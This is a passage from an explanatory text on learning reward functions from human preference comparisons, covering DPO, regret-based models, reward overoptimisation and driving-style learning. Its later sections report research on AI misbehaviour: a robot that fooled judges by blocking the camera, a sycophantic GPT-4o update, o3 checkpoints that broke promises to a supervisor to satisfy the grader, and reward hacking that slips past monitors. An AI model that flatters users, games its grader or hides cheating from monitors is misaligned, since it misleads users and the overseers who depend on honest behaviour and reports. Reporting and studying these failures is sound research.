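In words, the best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to compute, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

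*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π_ref(*y* | *x*)) + β ln *Z*(*x*)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the terms with *Z* cancel. That leaves a loss containing only the policy and the reference policy. If *y*₊ is the answer the person preferred and *y*₋ the other one,

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(*y*₊ | *x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*₊ | *x*)) − β ln(π(*y*₋ | *x*) ÷ π_ref(*y*₋ | *x*)))

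where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*)) is the function that turned a difference of 1 into 73 per cent.

The same loss works for a driving model that proposes a path through a scene. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist. The reference policy gives a 30 per cent probability to waiting and 60 per cent to squeezing past, and a person prefers waiting. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so the formula predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person prefers waiting, and the loss is 0.69. If training moves both probabilities to 45 per cent, waiting becomes 1.5 times as likely as before and squeezing past 0.75 times as likely, so the ratio of waiting to squeezing past doubles. With β = 1, the formula now predicts a 67 per cent chance that a person prefers waiting, and the loss falls to 0.41. With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 52 per cent, so the policy has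 to move much further from the reference policy to fit the same answer.

Each update makes the preferred path more likely and the other less likely. The update is largest when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

The 2023 tests of DPO used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's version above a human-written one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the standard procedure. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues later tested DPO against their own variant on a chatbot test, using the same 4-billion-parameter model for both, and measured win rates of 33 per cent for DPO and 55 per cent for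 the variant.

DPO still assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the policy also serves as the reward model, the learned reward is harder to inspect. A designer who wants to know how heavily a crash is penalised can give a separate reward model an example of a crash and read its score. With DPO, the designer has to calculate the score from a ratio of probabilities, which gives it only up to the term with *Z*.

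DPO's derivation also fits driving poorly. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) explain in *SP3O* that DPO needs complete trajectories from the same starting point, in a world where each action has a predictable result. If two clips begin in different streets, *Z* differs between them and doesn't cancel. Unpredictable traffic is a problem because DPO scores a drive by the car's own choices. Suppose a car pulls out in front of another in the same way twice, and the other driver brakes the first time but not the second. If each recording ends with the other driver's response, DPO has to give both the same score, although one ends in a crash. DPO therefore suits a planner that proposes whole paths for one fixed scene better than a car that learns from clips of real traffic. SP3O, the proposed alternative, accepts different starting points and unpredictable results and, like DPO, needs no reward model.

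### Judging the outcome or the decision

Both the original method and most of its successors assume that people prefer the clip with the higher summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip's actions fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results,

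regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

The value of a situation is the most reward the system could still collect from there. The choice formula is the same as before, except that the clip with less regret is now the more likely choice.

Their example involves two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car is already about to crash and swerves away with a scrape. With some invented numbers:

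| Clip | Value at start | Reward during clip | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 10 | 0 | −100 | 110 |
| Swerves and scrapes | 5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |

Under the summed-reward assumption, 99 per cent of people would prefer the car that is about to hit the wall, whereas under regret practically everyone would prefer the one that escapes. If a reward model that assumes summed reward is fitted to the second preference, it might assign a positive reward to scraping a wall.

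To see which assumption fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. After excluding those who hadn't understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret formula predicted these preferences better than the summed reward formula, but neither predicted individual answers well. Regret typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of 57 per cent (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54 per cent for summed reward (0.62) and 50 per cent for a coin toss (0.69).

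Pairs with the same difference in summed reward give more direct evidence. Among these, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, which summed reward can't explain. The regret formula also led the system to learn rewards that produced near-optimal driving more often when it had about 20 to 90 comparisons, but with about 180 or more, both formulas always did. In a task this simple, a better formula may therefore mostly reduce the number of comparisons people have to make, though a wrong assumption could do more lasting damage in a task where some mistakes are rare.

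### What can and can't be recovered

Knox and colleagues also prove that, under the summed-reward assumption, even perfect data can still lead to the wrong reward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but the robot now gains a point per step, so it maximizes its reward by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks. Early endings are hard to remove from a driving task, since a drive ends on arrival or in a crash.

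Chance also makes comparisons harder to interpret. People who judge only by results will prefer a winning lottery ticket to no ticket and no ticket to a losing one, whatever the odds, so even consistent answers can't show whether buying the ticket was wise. People who judge the decision can convey this. In thick fog with an even chance of a crash, someone may prefer a parked car even to one that happened to arrive safely. In the 10-kilometre example, that preference implies a crash penalty above 15. But to establish a penalty of 500,000 in the same way, the person would have to judge a risk of about one crash in 50,000 trips, which nobody can see in a video.

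Regret is harder to compute because it depends on the best possible behaviour under a reward function that is still changing. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids this problem with a substitution similar to DPO's. In a common form of reinforcement learning that favours some randomness, the logarithm of the best policy's probability for an action is proportional to how far that action falls short of the best. Engineers can therefore add up these logarithms over each clip and fit the policy directly to people's choices. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a version that measures each probability relative to a reference policy, so the formula is much like DPO's applied at each step.

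*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge behaviour by regret but the engineer assumes they judge it by summed reward. The reward model then learns how far each action falls short of the best one. The best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a car that always takes the highest-scoring action still drives well. But if a small error puts the best actions slightly above 0, a car that maximises its total reward gets more by staying on the road forever.

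Another remedy is to compare complete drives. If two drives start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, summed reward and regret always rank them the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories for its simulated judges because clips labelled by summed reward don't match human judgements. However, one comparison of long drives gives little information about which moment was responsible for the preference, and Assmus and colleagues note that people can hardly compare drives that last for hours.

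### What people expect the car to do next

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which becomes less likely the less they know about a task. Assmus and colleagues instead assume that viewers add up the reward in the clip and estimate how well the system they are watching would do afterwards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a similar formula, in which people add the reward they anticipate to the reward they have seen. Either formula can explain why someone prefers the car that escapes the wall, even if they don't know the perfect manoeuvre.

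Kim and colleagues' variant of DPO is also based on regret, and it beat DPO on most of their tests. But the preferences in its training data came from language models and answer checkers, so the results don't show that people choose by regret.

Experiments suggest that whether people's preferences follow summed reward or regret depends partly on what the researcher asks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could be steered towards either formula in the delivery game. Showing people each clip's summed reward or regret, with about 40 people per group, moved their choices towards the displayed measure. Training people to calculate either quantity, with ten people per group, also moved their choices towards it. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"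 shifted choices slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret.

In one of these experiments, untrained people's answers fitted regret more closely than the answers of people trained to add up rewards fitted summed reward. Getting people to follow the engineer's formula also doesn't guarantee a better result. In the main training experiment, people who had learned to sum rewards did so more faithfully, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what can be learned from summed rewards.

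A person's preference between two routes can also depend on how well they expect the car to drive. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that learns to take it may go over the edge if it steers imperfectly. In a small grid with cliffs, they simulated a judge who assumed flawless driving and another who knew about the errors. When the trained system took random actions half the time, training on the first judge's preferences led to an average return of −8.5, compared with −7.4 for the second. When only a tenth of its actions were random, the first judge's preferences led to the higher return, 3.1 against 1.5, so a more accurate belief didn't always help.

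They then showed people pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Every clip showed legal driving, but one car in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Before judging, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who saw the good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extremely high confidence, which came from 138 participants.

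Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges clips of how the current policy drives before asking for their preferences, and updating the clips as the car improves. The clips have to be representative, since leaving out the car's failures could lead judges to approve of manoeuvres it can't perform safely.

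## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

Engineers fit a reward model to behaviour that people have compared, so it is most accurate for similar behaviour. Training then moves the policy towards whatever behaviour the model scores highest, which may be very different from anything a person has judged.

Suppose people compare clips of a car overtaking a cyclist, leaving a gap of half a metre to two metres, and always prefer the wider gap. A reward model could fit every answer by giving one point per metre of gap. A car that maximises this reward would leave a gap of four or five metres, which on many roads would put it in the path of oncoming traffic. People's answers were all correct, but they never saw a clip in which the gap was too wide.

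Rare errors matter too, because training steers towards them. If a reward model badly overrates one manoeuvre in a thousand, a random sample of drives is unlikely to reveal the error, but a car that tries many thousands of manoeuvres and repeats the highest-scoring ones will probably find it.

In these cases the reward model fails to predict what people would say. People can also be wrong, and showing them the new behaviour helps to distinguish the two problems. If they object to the car in the oncoming lane, the model predicted their judgement wrongly, and their answers will help to correct it. If they approve of something they would reject with better information, the model has learned their mistake, and more answers of the same kind will only reinforce it.

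### A hand in front of the camera

The best-known example of human judges being fooled comes from early work on learning from people's choices between pairs of clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model may have predicted people's choices very well, since people preferred clips that looked like a convincing grasp.

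The robot need not have had any representation of the evaluators to learn this, though OpenAI describes such policies as tricking them. Presumably some of its movements happened to hide the gap between the hand and the object, people preferred those clips, and training made the movements more common.

The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This was possible because they had noticed the illusion and knew what information the judges lacked. That is fairly easy to work out for a grasp, but harder for a long report or a large computer program, where a person may choose a version that looks right over one that is right.

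### How quality rises and then falls

To measure the damage from a reward model's errors, researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. This model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers to written instructions, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

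One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Larger values of *n* mean harder optimisation. The distance from the language model's ordinary answers, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

With *d* for the square root of this distance, and the average ordinary answer set to zero, the gold score closely follows

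gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at *d* = 5 and returns to zero at *d* = 10. The table compares this with a less robust reward model, for which β = 0.25. The values of α and β are only for illustration.

| *d* | Answers per prompt (*n*) | Gold score if β = 0.1 | Gold score if β = 0.25 |
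|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | −15 |

With β = 0.1, nobody could generate enough answers to reach the peak by this method, so overoptimisation would not be a practical problem. With β = 0.25, the best number of answers to choose from is about 150, and picking the best of 22,000 is no better than picking the best of 6. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so an engineer who looked only at that score would see steady progress.

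Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, *d*(α − β ln *d*). Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement, so a given distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

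Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because harder selection still helped despite the noise in the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 videos. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but was no more prone to overoptimise, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is more reassuring than the result from Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, where larger networks exploited a flaw that smaller ones didn't, but it rests on only two policy sizes.

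The experiment also leaves out judging errors. The gold model defines what counts as good, so its judgements cannot be wrong. If people had supplied the comparisons, true quality might have peaked earlier or fallen faster than in these curves.

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which train the policy without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to a human-written one. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on answer length. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

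### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

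Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

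Optimising a reward can produce flattery even when flattery isn't part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a very simple policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on the quality of the action, but training also made traits more common if they tended to accompany quality and rarer if they tended to accompany poor actions.

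Repeated training can amplify even a slight preference for flattery. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers flatter the user, and users give a thumbs-up to 60 per cent of flattering answers and 50 per cent of the rest. If each round of training scales the probability of an answer by its chance of a thumbs-up, flattering answers make up 55 per cent after one round and 86 per cent after ten. Another reward signal that penalised flattery could stop this only if it had enough weight.

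OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. The user trial relied on evidence such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It was a poor way to detect the problem because much of this evidence was of the kind that had helped cause it.

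Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

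This looks more like an error in users' judgments than in a model's predictions of them, since users did reward agreement. A thumbs-up records how an answer seems at the time, and someone who likes being told that an impulsive plan is brilliant may later regret following it. But OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company didn't report how much each change contributed.

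### Following the grader

Neither the robot hand nor a flattering chatbot needs to know how people score it. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once systems could deliberately manipulate a reward model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examine a related possibility, that a language model learns to work out what its grader rewards and then does that. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

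This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the designers want. Asking the model isn't conclusive either, since a capable model may recognise the question as a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described only the preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate what they had read.

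Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers applied this procedure to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both saved during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
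|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke more promises when the leadership preferred honesty, so it was not following the leadership's wishes. The researchers found a similar but weaker trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership or an invented European law as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

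Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They also applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

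The o3 results come from unreleased versions and mostly from coding tasks, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The invented grader also marked code automatically. A model trained only on people's comparisons might behave differently, though it would also benefit from predicting its reward model's scores.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a course project that tried the same procedure on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

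One possible reason for such differences is how varied the training is. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every task, while a trick that suits one task is no use in the next. In the model, reward-seeking could start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough.

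Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Such measurements could help explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, which the toy model alone can't explain.

### What the remedies can fix

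The most direct remedy for errors of the reward model is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If engineers cover a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds and retrain the reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β*d* ln *k*

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning that reaches *d* = 7.4 ends with a gold score of about zero. Covering the same distance in four rounds would give about 5.1, compared with a maximum of 1.4 for one round. This is a prediction, not an experimental result. It assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Fresh comparisons also don't correct judges' mistakes, because people who mistook the robot's pose for a grasp would have approved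 of it again in every round.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy needs no new judgements. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping early. The policy ended up closer to where it began, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. They caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Stopping early helps a lot if training would otherwise go far past the peak in gold score, but the proxy's score, like watch time, doesn't show where that peak is.

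Several copies of the reward model, like those Christiano and colleagues used to select clips, can also form an ensemble, with their average or lowest score used as the reward. If one model wildly overrates a manoeuvre and the others don't, taking the lowest score keeps that error out of the reward. The method can't remove errors that the models share. If no clip shows a gap wider than two metres, all of them may give a car in the oncoming lane a high score. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as a reason their own results might not carry over to human judges, and it is also a reason to be cautious about ensembles.

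Better-informed judges address errors that the other remedies don't. The white lines in the grasping task worked, but they corrected only one illusion, which the researchers already understood. The GPT-4o episode gives some newer evidence. A few experienced testers sensed a problem that the trial with ordinary users didn't reveal, but their doubts were too vague to prevent the release. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let testers' judgements block a release even when the metrics look good.

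Reward-seeking is harder to train away. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets full marks in every new situation where the grader is right, so adding more such situations doesn't correct the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues discuss inoculation prompting, which reduces the conflict between what engineers ask for and what they reward, for instance by telling the model during training that a particular shortcut is acceptable. They conclude from earlier work that it partly helps but can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

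Penalising the cheating that an automated monitor detects can backfire, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose confining the training updates from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters, which engineers delete at the end. In their experiments, the remaining model did the task as intended, and deleting the parameters could remove even kinds of cheating that the monitor was unable to detect. They tested only small models and simple monitors. The method also depends on the monitor catching some of the cheating, so it would not have helped with the robot hand if nobody had noticed that it was empty.

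## Preference learning for cars and robots

Two cars can both drive safely but very differently. One joins a motorway through the first adequate gap, while the other waits for a larger one. Traffic law and collision penalties don't determine which is better, and passengers disagree.

Comparisons work better for learning driving style than for setting the size of a crash penalty, because designers can learn little about the penalty from people's answers. When both drives in a comparison are acceptable, people's answers depend on how they weigh speed against space, which is what the designer wants to learn.

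### Should a car drive like its passenger?

A car could also copy its passenger's own driving, which would require no questions. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would want that. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes when the car ahead slowed down. In a later session, they rode in four simulated autonomous cars that repeated some of these tasks. One car reproduced the participant's own driving, one reproduced another participant's, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. Participants didn't know that one of the cars drove like them, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering to make their own driving harder to recognise.

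The researchers scored how defensive each drive was, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a turn. Participants tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own, and 9 of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four test tasks. Yet on each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the car they thought drove most like them. Between 46 and 67 per cent misidentified their own style. One participant, riding in the car that copied them, said it left more room than they probably would have.

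A car that learned only from demonstrations would therefore learn how its passenger drives, which may not be how the passenger wants to be driven. The evidence that people want more defensive driving is weaker. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On another task, the average preferred style was more aggressive than participants' own, because several of them had driven more cautiously than the defensive car. Most participants were also under 25, they chose from only four styles, and the simulator didn't move.

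*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) reports a similar result from another simulator. Participants misidentified their own style, rated it lower than a passive one, and had difficulty telling the styles apart. This is also a problem for preference learning, because people can't give useful answers about a difference they don't notice.

### Choosing which drives to compare

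A passenger will answer only so many questions, so each one should be informative. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed a method that designs its own questions. It describes a drive by a few measured quantities, called features. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, lists five for driving: distance from the edges of the road, keeping to one lane, speed, pointing along the road, and distance from another car. The reward for a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum:

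*R*(ξ) = *w*₁Φ₁(ξ) + *w*₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + *w*₅Φ₅(ξ)

Each Φ is one feature added up over the drive. The designer chooses the features, and the passenger's answers determine the weights.

The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights instead of settling on one. At first, it treats them all as equally likely. After each answer, it updates the distribution:

new probability of *w* ∝ old probability of *w* × P(answer if the weights are *w*)

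The last term comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Weights that predicted the answer become more likely. The algorithm then builds the next question from scratch. It chooses a traffic scene, including the other car's movements, and two ways of driving through it, so that the answer will narrow the distribution as much as possible.

Suppose only two sets of weights remain and they are equally likely. A brisk passenger gives 2 points per unit of speed and 1 per unit of space around the car, while a cautious passenger gives 1 and 2. Merging now provides 3 units of speed and 2 of space, waiting provides 1 and 4, and a hesitant merge provides 2 and 1. The brisk passenger values the three options at 8, 6 and 5 points, and the cautious one at 7, 9 and 4.

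If passengers never make mistakes, asking whether to merge now or wait reveals which of the two passengers is in the car. The answer provides one bit of information, the amount that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Asking whether to merge now or hesitantly provides zero bits, because both passengers would rather merge now.

Real passengers do make mistakes. The information in an answer is then the uncertainty about what the passenger will say, minus the uncertainty that would remain on average if the algorithm already knew the weights. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the questions compare as follows:

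| Question | Brisk passenger picks the first | Cautious passenger picks the first | Average | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now or wait? | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0.47 bits |
| Merge now or merge hesitantly? | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| Merge now or merge now? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The question in the last row is absurd, but the 2017 method could have chosen it. That method picks the question that will remove the most probability from the distribution whatever the answer, which in effect means a question with even odds. The first and last questions both have even odds. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) shows that comparing a trajectory with itself can be the best possible question by this standard, and proposes choosing questions by how much information they provide instead. In simulations, this led to faster learning and easier questions, so the simulated people gave fewer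 wrong answers, especially early on.

Sadigh first tested the 2017 method on a simulated passenger with known weights. It came closer to those weights than versions that used random scenes or picked questions from a fixed list, and after 200 questions its estimates were close to the true weights. She also proved that, if numerical errors are ignored, the method removes at least 95 per cent as much probability as the best possible strategy when it can ask three times as many questions.

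In a study with human participants, each person answered only ten questions. They preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. However, most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that the method can personalise a car. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limited features and simulator. Another possible reason is that the method started from the same reference distribution for everyone, and ten answers may not have been enough to move far from it.

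### Getting more from each passenger

Designing a good question takes a lot of computation. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured an average of 79 seconds to compute each driving question, during which the passenger has to wait. They reduced this to about 5.5 seconds by preparing ten questions at a time. At these rates, 70 questions take about 6 minutes instead of 92.

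However, the ten most informative questions may be nearly identical. To avoid this, the algorithm starts with 200 promising questions, finds the two that are most alike and drops the less informative one. It repeats this until ten are left. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also attributes the poor results of asking random questions to redundancy.

Asking questions in batches saves time but usually doesn't reduce the number of questions needed, because the algorithm can't use any of the answers until it has all ten. In Bıyık and Sadigh's simplest simulation, the batch method needed more questions than the original method to reach the same accuracy. In two more complicated tasks, the original method did poorly, probably because its search for a good question got stuck.

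Ten people then answered 150 driving questions each. About 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible steering at a fixed speed. As in the 2017 study, most people had similar preferences. Of the two exceptions, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. A method that learns personal preferences accurately will learn these too, so designers must decide which weights passengers may set. Collision avoidance probably shouldn't be one of them.

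Demonstrations can reduce the number of questions a person must answer. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that comparisons are inefficient because each answer only chooses between two options, while the reward function has many continuous parameters. Their method uses demonstrations to estimate the reward roughly and comparisons to refine it. If a demonstration ruled out seven-eighths of the equally likely parameter settings, it would save three error-free questions. But people may not want a car that drives as they do, so a driving demonstration should count as weak evidence that later comparisons can overrule.

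Another way to learn more from a comparison is to ask for the reason behind it. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people choose between two drives and then say which feature was most responsible for their choice. The algorithm assumes that people tend to name the feature for which the weight multiplied by the difference between the two drives is largest. Their driving simulator had seven features, so the second answer could provide at most 2.8 more bits of information.

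Ten students answered 20 comparisons that also asked them to name a feature and 20 that did not. The researchers learned a reward from each set and showed the students the resulting driving in ten new scenes. Students preferred the car trained with the extra answers 74 per cent of the time. Both sets had the same number of comparisons, but those with the extra question took more effort. In a pilot study, people also answered the comparisons more consistently when they had to name a feature, possibly because the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge.

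### Features that nobody wrote down

All these methods depend on the features the designer chooses. If no feature measures jolts, the car can't learn to avoid them, however many answers people give. A feature can also enter the reward in the wrong form. In the earlier example of overtaking a cyclist, a reward of one point per metre of gap sends the car into the oncoming lane, and changing the number of points per metre doesn't help.

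*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) addresses the second problem. A Gaussian process fits a flexible curve to the answers and estimates how uncertain the curve is at each point. The reward could therefore rise until the gap between cars reaches two metres, then fall. If nobody has judged a gap of four metres, the uncertainty there will be high, which is a reason to ask about it. In the paper's simulations, this approach could represent rewards that a weighted sum can't, and choosing questions actively required less data than choosing them at random. But a person still had to decide to measure the distance to the other car.

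Christiano and colleagues' reward models were neural networks that learned their own features, but they needed hundreds of human comparisons for each simulated robotics task. The driving studies, which used hand-written features, used between 10 and 150 comparisons per person. The tasks are too different to show fairly how many comparisons hand-written features save, but the gap suggests why researchers who wanted to learn one passenger's taste kept using them. Hand-written features also let a designer see how much weight the car gives to speed.

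### Preference pairs without passengers

Engineers can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse paths to refine planners that propose whole paths through a scene. In their July 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues call the construction of these pairs the central design choice.

Some preference pairs come from human behaviour. Yang and colleagues' TakeAD builds them from moments when an expert took over from the system. A takeover shows that the expert found the car's driving unacceptable, but not which of two acceptable drives a passenger would prefer. Drive My Way adapts to a person's driving habits and to requests in ordinary language. The requests may be a better guide than the habits, because many of Basu and colleagues' participants preferred a driving style other than their own.

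Pairs can also come from rules. In Shang, Chen and colleagues' *DriveDPO* (2025), the main rule is the score from the NAVSIM benchmark:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a path that leaves the road scores 0 however comfortable it is. For each scene, the system samples 1,024 paths from the planner. The preferred path has the best combination of this score and closeness to the path a human drove. The rejected path is the closest to the human's among those that score below 0.3. The planner therefore learns from paths that look human but are unsafe, such as a slightly wide turn that ends off the road.

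Before this training, the planner's average score was 88.8 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Pairing the best path with the worst raised the planner's score to 89.3, and using the unsafe paths that looked human raised it to 90.0, so more than half of the gain came from choosing harder comparisons.

No one compared any of these paths. The pairs reflect the benchmark designers' decision that progress counts two and a half times as much as comfort, and a passenger who gets carsick might weigh them differently. DPO can make a planner follow such a formula more closely, but it can't add anything the formula leaves out. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a preset composite score can't capture every risk.

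### When a model does the comparing

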